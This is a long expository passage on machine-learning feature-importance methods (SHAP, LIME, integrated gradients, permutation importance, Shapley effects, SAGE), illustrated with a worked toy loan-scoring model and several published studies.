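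Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the hypothesis class (the kind of model) and regards a controlled experiment on 20 datasets as the strongest evidence. With the same training and test cases, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. XGBoost and logistic regression correlated at 0.37 on average, and 61.9 per cent of their comparisons fell below 0.5.

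The two XGBoost models in this control were probably identical, in which case their perfect agreement is no evidence of how much training can vary within a class. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, notes that boosted trees, the type of model XGBoost builds, are deterministic unless the algorithm trains on random subsets of rows or columns. Thackshanaramana reports using XGBoost's default settings, which use every row and column. The experiment still shows that the two kinds of model can give different explanations after training on the same data.

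The models also differed more than "same prediction" suggests. Two models can both label a person high-risk even if one gives a probability of 51 per cent and the other 99 per cent. The logistic regression was less accurate overall, at 79.2 per cent compared with 81.8 to 82.7 per cent for the tree-based models. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what the models had learned about a case.

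Thackshanaramana acknowledges other limits. The main study covers only tabular data and yes-or-no outcomes. With LIME, another attribution method, the gap between the two kinds of comparison shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, so SHAP itself may account for part of the result. Neural networks don't fit the account well either, because pairs of them had an average correlation of only 0.55, and 34.4 per cent of pairs fell below 0.5. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how random sampling in SHAP software can add variation even when the model is fixed, but Thackshanaramana found this variation small compared with the differences between models.

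Bensmail found large differences in feature importance between models of the same class. The study trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue, using 100 random splits of the patients and 100 strengths of the penalty on large weights. The average accuracy of strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits, and for weakly penalised models in none.

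Researchers often respond to such disagreement by averaging the explanations from many models. Bensmail simulated this and found that the resulting list of 50 genes shared, on average, 41 with the closest single model. The range of penalties the simulated researcher chose to try mostly determined which model was closest. In a second experiment, Bensmail rebuilt a published study's model on 20 resamples of its patients. No model's top 50 genes included more than 23 from the averaged list. That list was an accurate average, but it didn't describe any model whose accuracy anyone had tested.

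### Averaging models before measuring importance

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, propose averaging the models' predictions first and then measuring the importance of features to the combined model. Their target is a feature's importance to the best possible model, so they treat differences between trained models as error. They divide a model's excess loss, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model, into three parts:

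excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises when no model in the class matches the best possible rule, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Estimation error comes from training on a limited number of cases. Optimisation error comes from the training process, including random choices such as a neural network's starting weights. Paillard and colleagues link the Rashomon effect to optimisation error.

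Averaging importance scores makes them steadier, but each score still contains the errors of its own model. Averaging the models' predictions lets some of those errors cancel. If one model's prediction is 4 points too high and another's is 4 points too low, each has a squared error of 16, but the average of the two predictions is correct. Under squared error, the loss of the averaged prediction is never greater than the average loss of the individual models.

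For retraining importance, the error in the score is roughly the excess loss of the model without the feature minus the excess loss of the model with it. Paillard and colleagues calculate that combining B models multiplies this error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

where ρ is the correlation between the models' outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the error to 55 per cent of its original size. The calculation leaves out the error from a finite test set and assumes that the models' systematic errors cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other. In simulations where the true importance was known, combining the models first gave more accurate scores and identified the relevant features more reliably.

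Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a health study. A combination of ten models explained 62 per cent of the variation, compared with an average of 54 per cent for the individual models. The combined model gave clearer scores to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the true importance of each protein.

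The advantage mostly disappears for permutation importance, because the same model makes the predictions before and after the shuffle and much of its error cancels anyway. That result also assumes that every combination of feature values can occur, which isn't true of the loan model. Averaging the 10·x1 and 10·x2 versions produces 5·x1 + 5·x2, where x1 has an importance of 12.5. Averaging the two versions' scores for x1 gives 25. We can't use accuracy to choose between these figures, because every version predicts perfectly.

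### The deployed model, the procedure or the set of good models

*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes explaining a fixed model from explaining a "learner", which means averaging the explanation over the models that a training procedure would produce from different data. Suppose the lender's algorithm picks one of the income records at random and this time picked x1. The permutation importance of x1 is 50 for the deployed model and 25 on average for the procedure. It ranges from 0 to 50 over the set of good models with non-negative weights.

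Reporting the 50 assumes that the reader cares about this particular formula, including how it treats combinations of records that have never occurred. Reporting the 25 requires agreement on whether the procedure includes only the random seed or also the sampling of applicants and the choice of penalty, and Bensmail's results suggest that this decision can change the answer substantially. Reporting the range requires a class of models, a loss and a tolerance, and a model that no one would ever train has as much influence on the endpoints as the model that most analysts would choose.

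An explanation of why a lender rejected an applicant should describe the deployed model, because only that model produced the applicant's score. If a clerk wrongly recorded x1 as 0, the applicant lost 10 points under the deployed formula and needs to know that x1 was responsible. An average over other models the lender might have used would hide this. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) similarly holds that explanations should expose differences between competing models.

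But the lender's choice of that formula also affected the applicant. Under 10·x2 the clerk's mistake would not have changed the applicant's score, and under 5·x1 + 5·x2 it would have lowered it by 5 points. The deployed model's importance scores can't show that the lender had equally accurate alternatives. Similarly, if the bottom of the importance range for a feature such as sex is close to zero, the developer could have built a model of similar accuracy that hardly relied on it.

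The lender may also retrain the model every month. If the next model uses x2 instead of x1, an applicant who spent weeks correcting x1 will have gained nothing, so advice about future applications has to take the training procedure into account. In research like Efron's, there may be no deployed model at all. A biologist deciding which genes to study in the laboratory has little reason to favour the 348 that one forest happened to use over the 364 that worked just as well.

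## What makes a feature important to one prediction?

An applicant with a stable income and a bankruptcy scores 10 and wants to know why. The best-known methods for explaining a single prediction use the model's slopes (gradients and integrated gradients), a simple model that imitates it (LIME), or comparisons with other people's records (Shapley values).

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient lists a model's slopes at one input. The slope for a feature, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. In the loan model, the slopes are 10, 0 and −60 for every applicant. Analysts often multiply each slope by the feature's value, which gives 10, 0 and −60 for the bankrupt applicant, and 10, 0 and 0 for someone with a stable income and no bankruptcy.

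Measuring importance by slope can miss a feature that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the slopes along a straight line from a baseline, x′, to the actual input, x:

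attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input, so the integral is the average slope along the way. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. For functions without jumps, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the attributions still add up to approximately this difference.

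The condition about jumps matters if the lender approves everyone who scores at least 50, because the decision then jumps from no to yes at 50 and is flat everywhere else. Both methods would give every feature zero, even for someone the lender refused because of a bankruptcy, so an analyst has to explain the score instead of the decision.

The straight line that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line. Shapley values, which average the effect of changing one input at a time over the possible orders, attribute one-half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the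 other.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, take a different approach with LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It imitates the model near one input with something simple enough to read, in five steps:

1. Describe the input by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by switching off random parts.
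3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K parts to the model's outputs, and report its weights as the explanation.

Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy of the original, z′ records which parts of the original it keeps, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width the analyst chooses.

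For the bankrupt applicant, LIME would switch records from 1 to 0 and recover weights of 10, 0 and −60, because the loan formula is a weighted sum. If K were 1, its explanation would include only the bankruptcy.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model correctly classified 94 per cent of posts that were not in its training data. But LIME's explanation for one post consisted largely of words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", a problem that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

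LIME can fail when the parts in the first step don't match what the model responds to. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching off patches of a photograph won't show that the tone was responsible. Changing one of LIME's parameters can also reduce an important feature's weight to zero, according to a proof cited in *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026). The paper notes that different runs can give different results because the altered copies are random.

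### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies them to predictions under the name SHAP. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

The calculation reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Until it reveals a feature, it fills the gap with values from other people's records and averages the resulting outputs. Let v(S) be this average when the features in S have the applicant's values. The lender starts with nothing revealed, so v is the average score:

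60 + 10 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.01 = 64.4

Revealing the applicant's stable income (x1) raises this to 69.4. Revealing the duplicate record (x2) changes nothing, and revealing the bankruptcy (x3) lowers it to 10, the actual score. The contributions are therefore +5, 0 and −59.4.

The order can matter in other models, so a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order. With M features, the value for feature i is

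φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Three features have six orders, and in the loan model all six give the same contributions because the formula adds up separate effects. For example, if the bankruptcy comes first, the average drops from 64.4 to 5, and the stable income then raises it to 10. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for weighted sums like this one, in which the attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

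The same person without the bankruptcy scores 70, with attributions of +5, 0 and +0.6.

These figures come from marginal replacement, which fills in missing features without regard to those already revealed. It can pair the applicant's x2 with another person's x1, even if the two contradict each other. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional replacement, which keeps the filled-in values plausible, and offer marginal replacement as an approximation for independent features. In practice, people mainly use the marginal version.

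With many features there are too many orders to try, so software usually relies on samples. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) criticises existing methods for not reporting the uncertainty that sampling creates.

### Compared with what?

Few people would list never having been bankrupt as a reason for their score, yet it earns 0.6 points here. The points come from the comparison: the average applicant has one-hundredth of a bankruptcy, which costs 0.6. A different comparison gives different attributions, even though the model and the applicant stay the same:

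| Bankrupt applicant with a stable income, compared with | Score of comparison | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 64.4 | +5 | 0 | −59.4 |
| Average of approved applicants | 65 | +5 | 0 | −60 |
| Stable income, no bankruptcy | 70 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| No stable income, no bankruptcy | 60 | +10 | 0 | −60 |
| No stable income, bankruptcy | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is correct and adds up to the applicant's score of 10, but income is the only feature that matters in the last row and doesn't matter at all in the third.

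No applicant has the average score of 64.4. Merrick and Taly show that attributions under marginal replacement are averages of comparisons with individual cases. The −59.4 for bankruptcy is the weighted average of −60 against the 99 per cent of applicants who have not been bankrupt and 0 against the 1 per cent who have. The +5 for income is the average of +10 against half of the applicants and 0 against the other half, so it matches neither comparison.

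A comparison with the average can also hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends hiring every man and no woman, when 90 per cent of applicants are men. The average recommendation is 0.9 and a man's is 1, so being male gets an attribution of only 0.1. The same method gives a woman −0.9 for her sex. An auditor who read only the explanations sent to successful applicants might conclude that sex hardly mattered. If the comparison treats every combination of features as equally common, the man's figure rises to 0.5.

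Researchers have looked for a neutral baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. They admit that an image of random noise also contains no objects. Because the formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, a black baseline gives any black pixel in the photograph an importance of zero, even if that pixel helps the network recognise a black cat.

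*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) places the baseline on the decision boundary, where the model's output is neutral between the two decisions. No real applicant scores exactly 50, the lender's cut-off, but a hypothetical one with a fraction of a bankruptcy can. An applicant with a stable income and one-third of a bankruptcy scores 50, and so does one with no stable income and one-sixth of a bankruptcy. Compared with the first baseline, the bankrupt applicant's attributions are 0 for income and −40 for bankruptcy. Compared with the second, they are +10 and −50. Requiring a neutral baseline is therefore not enough to determine the attributions.

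Tables of personal data often have no obvious blank value. If a lender codes four types of housing as 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero is a type of housing and the average is meaningless. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) reports tests of several baselines with four attribution methods on such data. The choice of baseline could dramatically affect how well the attributions distinguished between cases, and some common baselines rarely worked.

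The baseline is one of several choices an analyst can't avoid. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Depending on the method, someone has to decide what a missing feature means, what baseline to compare the input with, which path to follow between the baseline and the input, or which altered inputs count as nearby. They propose that studies report these decisions alongside the attributions.

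### No true outcome is needed

All of these calculations use the model's outputs, not the true outcome, so the lender can explain a score when it makes a decision, before it learns whether the borrower will repay. Permutation and retraining importance require the true outcome because they measure the model's errors.

It also means that an attribution can be large where the model is wrong. Birth month had a permutation importance of 0 in the faulty loan model, which adds 20 points for people born in the first half of the year. Under SHAP, birth month gets +10 for an applicant born in March and −10 for one born in October, twice the size of the attribution for a stable income. The March applicant's score is 20 points too high and the October applicant's is correct, but the attributions don't show which score is wrong. They do show that birth month affected both scores, which either applicant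 would need to establish in a complaint.

### Credit for a feature that the output ignores

The bankruptcy attribution describes a feature that really did change the applicant's score. Amoukou and Brunel argue that Shapley values can also credit features that did not. Their example is a model that switches between formulas, and a simplified version shows the problem. (Its x3 has nothing to do with bankruptcy.)

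f = x3 if x6 is positive, and 0 otherwise

Suppose x6 is positive half the time, x3 averages 0, and the two are independent. One person has x3 = 10 and a negative x6. The output is 0 and would be 0 for any value of x3.

The average output is also 0. Revealing x3 first raises the average to 5, because x6 is still unknown and the 10 would count half of the time. Revealing x6 then brings it back to 0. If x6 is revealed first, neither step changes anything. Averaging the two orders gives x3 an attribution of +2.5 and x6 one of −2.5.

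The +2.5 comes from the formula for people with a positive x6, which the model did not apply to this person. If nine people in ten had a positive x6, the attributions would be +4.5 and −4.5, even though this person's data, the model and the output would not change. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this result for models made of linear pieces, which include many neural networks. They assume independent features and exact calculations, so correlated features and sampling error cannot explain the result. They find that LIME also works poorly on such models. Their proposal, R-LOCO, applies a whole-model score within groups of similar cases.

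A defender of SHAP can reply that the score is meant for a different question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites research showing that people explain things to one another by contrasts, saying why this happened and not that. Merrick and Taly also read attributions as contrasts. Suppose we compare the person with someone who has x3 = 0 and a positive x6. The person's high x3 would have raised the output by 10 if x6 had stayed positive, but the negative x6 cancelled that gain, so the Shapley values are +5 for x3 and −5 for x6. When we compare the person with anyone who has a negative x6, both values are 0. Averaging over everyone gives +2.5 for x3 and −2.5 for x6.

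This reply shows that the numbers have a coherent meaning, but readers may not recognise it. Someone who sees +2.5 beside x3 would reasonably expect that changing x3 would change the output, and it wouldn't. Amoukou and Brunel hold that an attribution method should assign zero to a feature that neither affects the output nor is statistically related to a feature that does. The disagreement is largely about whether "affects" refers to this person's output or to the model as a whole.

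Reporting more than one number per feature would help. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) separates what a feature does on its own from what it does alongside the person's other values. In the example, x3 has an effect of +5 alone and 0 in context, and Oh's method would label it "gated", meaning another feature has switched it off. The Shapley value of +2.5 is the average of the two effects. Oh found that, on eight real datasets, 45 to 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels.

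Another approach looks only at the model's behaviour near the person's input. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that SHAP and integrated gradients can give arbitrarily different attributions to two models that behave identically around an input, because the models differ elsewhere. The VARSHAP method makes small random changes around the input and measures how much the output's variance shrinks when each feature is held fixed. If x6 is well below zero, small changes won't make it positive, so x3 correctly gets an attribution of about zero. But x6 also gets about zero, even though x3 did not count because x6 is negative.

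In a linear model, the size of a VARSHAP attribution depends only on the feature's weight and how much the feature varies in the data. For the loan model, the attributions of income and bankruptcy are in the ratio 25 to 35.64 for every applicant. Two applicants who differ only in whether they have been bankrupt would get the same explanation, even though one scores 10 and the other 70. VARSHAP measures how sensitive a prediction is to changes in the features, which doesn't answer the rejected applicant's question of why the score was low.

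### What an outsider can learn from an attribution

The examples so far used formulas that everyone can see, but a real applicant sees only a score and some attributions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what the applicant learns about the model.

Günther and colleagues represent what the person already knows as a set of models that the lender might be using. The score rules out every model that would have given a different score, and the explanation then rules out every remaining model that would have come with a different explanation. By their definition, the explanation is informative if the models left at the end are less complex, as a set, than the models left after the score alone, so ruling out a few odd models is not enough. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best model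 in a set can match random labels on a sample of points.

Suppose a person knows only that the model is a decision tree with at most three levels of splits. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero at their own data rules out only the trees that jump exactly there, so the explanation is accurate but uninformative.

The main negative results concern large sets of models. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can bend sharply near one input to have any slope there, whatever its outputs elsewhere. SHAP uses more of the model, but it is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Under marginal replacement, a person's SHAP values depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that exactly match that person's on at least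 one feature. A deep enough tree can reproduce all of these and still give almost any output for other inputs. More generally, SHAP values for 20 features give 20 equations for more than a million unknown averages.

Explanations become informative again when the person knows that the model is simple. If it is linear, the score and the gradient determine it completely. The score and the SHAP values also determine the loan model if the applicant knows the averages, because dividing +5 by 0.5 gives the weight of 10, and dividing −59.4 by 0.99 gives −60. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, and that gradients are informative for functions whose slopes are limited in size and change slowly. Alternatively, the developer can strengthen the explanation by guaranteeing that it changes only gradually within a stated distance of the person's data. This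 guarantee makes gradients informative for functions with limited slopes.

Günther and colleagues argue that a local explanation should tell people something about the model's behaviour on other inputs, because every practical method examines that behaviour. They expect the objection that a local explanation should justify one decision, not reveal the whole model. They find it hard to imagine that current methods, without added guarantees, are suitable for audits or for the explanations that the European Union's AI Act requires.

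However, their definition of an informative explanation is demanding. Subtracting the SHAP values from the score always gives the average score, here 64.4, which an applicant may well want to know. If the model could be a tree of any depth, the definition doesn't count this as informative, because trees with that average can match random labels as well as trees without that restriction. The results also show only whether an explanation is informative, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much information it contains to later work. Their strongest practical point is that the applicant can't infer from the attributions alone what the lender would do with a slightly different application.

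Developers know more about their models, and attributions have helped them find faults. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a chemistry network gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which had not fully combined information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### Watermarks and bright pixels

In a well-known success of this kind, an attribution method applied to a model that told horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared more often in one class than in the other, and researchers concluded that the method had exposed the model's shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the watermark would have been highlighted anyway.

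Clark and colleagues took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the first, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it was no clue. The third had no watermarks. They trained image networks on each version, then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

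The two groups of networks had learned different things. Those trained with the useful watermark ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture 92 per cent of the time when the watermark still helped tell dogs from cats, but only 79 per cent when it did not. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark did so about 89 per cent of the time in both cases.

The attributions barely reflected this difference. Regardless of how the network had been trained, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in this measure, depending on the method, while whether it had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3 per cent. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all, also highlighted the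 watermark.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mainly follow salience, or how much part of an image stands out. When they reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high numbers, three of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. One of the three, integrated gradients, did so only for networks whose training images included watermarks. The baseline may be part of the reason. If it consists of zeros, as black does under the usual coding, integrated gradients multiplies the slopes by larger numbers for brighter pixels.

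Some of the importance attributed to the watermark may have been accurate. When watermarks appeared, the accuracy of networks trained without them fell from 90 per cent to between 85 and 87 per cent, so the watermark did affect their outputs. It also received the most importance in these networks. And because Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, positive and negative effects within the watermark would still count as importance even if they cancelled out. But this can't easily explain why the attributions were so similar for networks that relied on the watermark and networks that had learned to disregard it.

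The study used one type of image network and the methods' default settings, so it doesn't show that attributions for loan applications have the same fault. But it does undermine the inference in the horse-and-car case. A highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut unless the analyst also checks a model trained on images where the watermark was unrelated to the label, or tests whether the original model's accuracy falls on such images.

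## Can scores for single predictions be averaged into importance for the whole model?

A lender that has explained every applicant's score has a table of attributions, with one row per applicant and one column per feature. To turn this into a whole-model ranking, analysts usually ignore the signs and average each column:

importance of feature j = average of |φⱼ(x)| over all cases x

Here φⱼ(x) is the SHAP value of feature j for case x. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who had experience with such tools. All ten used these rankings. They used them to check that a model relied on sensible features, to choose features for closer study and to describe models to colleagues. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners also tend to discard features with small averages.

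In the loan model, x1 has a SHAP value of +5 for people with a stable income and −5 for everyone else, so its average size is 5. The unused duplicate, x2, gets 0 under marginal replacement. Bankruptcy, x3, has a value of −59.4 for one applicant in 100 and +0.6 for the rest, so its average size is 0.01 × 59.4 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 1.188. Half of that average comes from people who have never been bankrupt. A lender who discarded bankruptcy because of its low average would score one applicant in 100 about 60 points too high.

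The figures of 5 and 1.188 are also the permutation importances under absolute error, because the loan model makes no errors and adds up separate effects of yes-or-no features. Permutation importance put bankruptcy first under squared error, which raises the question of whether squaring the SHAP values does the same.

### Averages, squares and maximums

In the loan model, the average squared SHAP value is 25 for income and 35.64 for bankruptcy. *CIMLA* (2023), which presents a method for finding differences between causal networks, takes the square root of this average instead of using the average absolute value. The justification is that in a linear model whose features are independent and each have a variance of 1, the root mean square of a feature's SHAP values equals the size of its weight, which analysts already use as a measure of importance. The root mean squares for the loan model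 are 5 for income and 5.97 for bankruptcy.

Bankruptcy's lead is much larger when features are ranked by the maximum, at 59.4 to 5. SHAP's developers acknowledge in the documentation for its *beeswarm plot*, a chart of the attributions for every case, that the default average places less emphasis on "rare but high magnitude impacts". They suggest sorting by the maximum to find features that matter greatly to individual people.

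Keeping the signs doesn't work here, because the positive and negative values cancel and every feature's average is zero. Under marginal replacement, this happens with any model if the explained cases and the comparison cases come from the same population, because explaining Ann's score by comparison with Bob's gives the opposite attributions to explaining Bob's by comparison with Ann's. Signed averages can be more useful with a fixed baseline. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both signed and absolute values to select inputs. Averaging the signed values and then taking the absolute value plays down features that push predictions in different directions, while averaging the absolute values finds the most active features.

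Okeson and colleagues compared the usual average with three other summaries. The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attributions. The typical range is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which leaves out extreme cases. The third counts how often a feature is among the three most important for a case. The loan model has only three features, so the table below instead counts how often each ranks first.

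| Summary of SHAP values | Income (x1) | Bankruptcy (x3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with signs | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute value | 5 | 1.188 |
| Root mean square | 5 | 5.97 |
| Largest absolute value | 5 | 59.4 |
| Range | 10 | 60 |
| Typical range | 10 | 0 |
| Applicants for whom it comes first | 99% | 1% |

Whether a rare, large effect counts depends on how the scores are summarized. For example, bankruptcy has a typical range (5th to 95th percentile) of zero because both percentiles fall among people who have never been bankrupt.

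Real data produced similar reversals. Okeson and colleagues trained one model on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average absolute SHAP value but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by the average, well above weekly working hours (0.73 compared with 0.43), but it was among the top three features for fewer people (20 per cent compared with 34 per cent). Their second model predicted the risk of death using data from NHANES, a health study that followed people over time. Red and white blood cell counts both had large ranges, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range.

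Seven of the ten developers then examined one of these models, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. Five treated disagreements between the rankings as leads to investigate. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped data. The extra rankings also made the developers less sure they understood the model, which Okeson and colleagues considered better than misplaced confidence. Several worried about how long it would take to compare four rankings at work. The interviews lasted about an hour and everyone saw the usual ranking first, so we can't tell from them whether the developers' conclusions became more accurate or only more cautious.

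### Shapley effects and SAGE

An analyst can also apply the Shapley formula directly to a quantity that describes the whole model. The single-prediction and whole-model versions differ only in which quantity serves as the model's output (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*).

Shapley effects divide up the variance of the model's predictions. The value of a set of features S is

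v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S])

This is how much the average prediction varies between groups, where the people in each group share the same values for the features in S. In the loan model, knowing either income record, or both, accounts for a variance of 25, and knowing about bankruptcy accounts for 35.64. Whichever income record comes first in an order gets all 25, so each gets 12.5 on average. The Shapley effects are 12.5 each for x1 and x2 and 35.64 for x3, which add up to the full variance of 60.64.

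Bankruptcy now comes first because variance squares the deviations. Splitting the credit for income between two records doesn't explain the change, since even their combined score of 25 is below bankruptcy's. If the lender calculates ordinary SHAP values with conditional replacement, which also splits the credit, the average absolute values are 2.5 for each income record and 1.188 for bankruptcy, so each income record still ranks above bankruptcy.

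Shapley effects are averages of single-case scores, though not of ordinary SHAP values. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) describe the connection in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*. For one person, the value of a set of features is the squared difference between the average prediction for people who match that person on those features and the average prediction for everyone. The Shapley values of this squared difference give each feature a score for that person, and averaging these scores over everyone gives the Shapley effects. For the bankrupt applicant with a stable income, the scores are about 3,132 for bankruptcy and −86.5 for each income record. The income records have negative scores because a stable income moves this applicant's prediction back towards the average.

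Single-case scores can be added up if they measure the right thing. Harel and colleagues set two conditions for consistency between the levels. The value of each set of features for the whole population must be the average of its values for single cases, and each feature's importance must be the average of its single-case importances. Ordinary SHAP values can't meet these conditions and also produce a useful ranking. With conditional replacement, the average value of every set of features is zero, so the consistent importance of every feature would be zero too. Averaging absolute values instead gives a usable ranking, but the result no longer meets the conditions.

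SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, keeps this link by dividing up predictive performance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), who introduced it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set of features as

v(S) = E[L(average prediction, Y)] − E[L(f_S(X_S), Y)]

where L is the loss, Y is the true outcome and f_S is the model's average prediction given the features in S. The value is how much the loss falls when the model can use S. SAGE scores add up to the model's total improvement over predicting the average for everyone. Covert and colleagues prove that they are also the averages of single-case Shapley values calculated for the loss instead of the prediction.

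Many other whole-model scores are averages too. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that permutation importance averages the rise in loss across cases, and that LIME's whole-model score averages absolute LIME weights. The scores differ in what they measure for each case.

For the best possible model under squared error, SAGE scores equal the Shapley effects, so the loan model's scores are again 12.5 for each income record and 35.64 for bankruptcy. But the analyst still has to choose a loss, and that choice determines whether rare errors count heavily. Under absolute error, the scores are 2.29 for each income record and 0.97 for bankruptcy, so income again ranks above bankruptcy.

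SAGE and Shapley effects can also give a harmful feature scores with opposite signs. In the faulty loan model, which gives 20 undeserved points to people born in the first half of the year, birth month has the highest average absolute SHAP value (10) and the highest Shapley effect (100) of any feature. Its SAGE score under squared error is −100, because using birth month makes the predictions worse.

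This makes SAGE useful for finding faults. Covert and colleagues corrupted the test data for a model that predicted the results of a bank's marketing calls, for example by recording the length of calls in seconds instead of minutes. The corrupted feature's SAGE score fell sharply, which showed where the problem was.

They also tested whether SAGE scores predict how useful a set of features will be. For each of five datasets, they chose several thousand sets of features, trained a new model on each set and correlated its performance with the set's total importance. SAGE was the best or nearly the best method on every dataset, but its lead over permutation importance was often tiny. The correlations were 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance on the bank data, and 0.487 and 0.486 on images of handwritten digits. Retraining importance did badly on the digits (−0.45), since a model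 can easily do without any single pixel. The experiment didn't include the most common practice, averaging absolute SHAP values, so it is no evidence that SAGE does better than that.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can credit a feature the model doesn't use, as it does with x2. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it desirable in some cases. In practice, their algorithm approximates SAGE with marginal replacement, and Burk and colleagues offer the marginal version under a separate name. The marginal version gives x1 all 25 points and x2 none.

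### Adding direction to the ranking

Average absolute values don't show whether a feature raises or lowers predictions. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller report. The analyst selects the features with the highest average absolute SHAP values and fits a weighted sum of them to the model's predictions. The table lists each feature's SHAP importance beside its weight, with a confidence interval and a p-value. It also gives the fidelity, the share of the variation in the predictions that the weighted sum reproduces, and a measure of how stable the weights are when the analyst resamples the cases.

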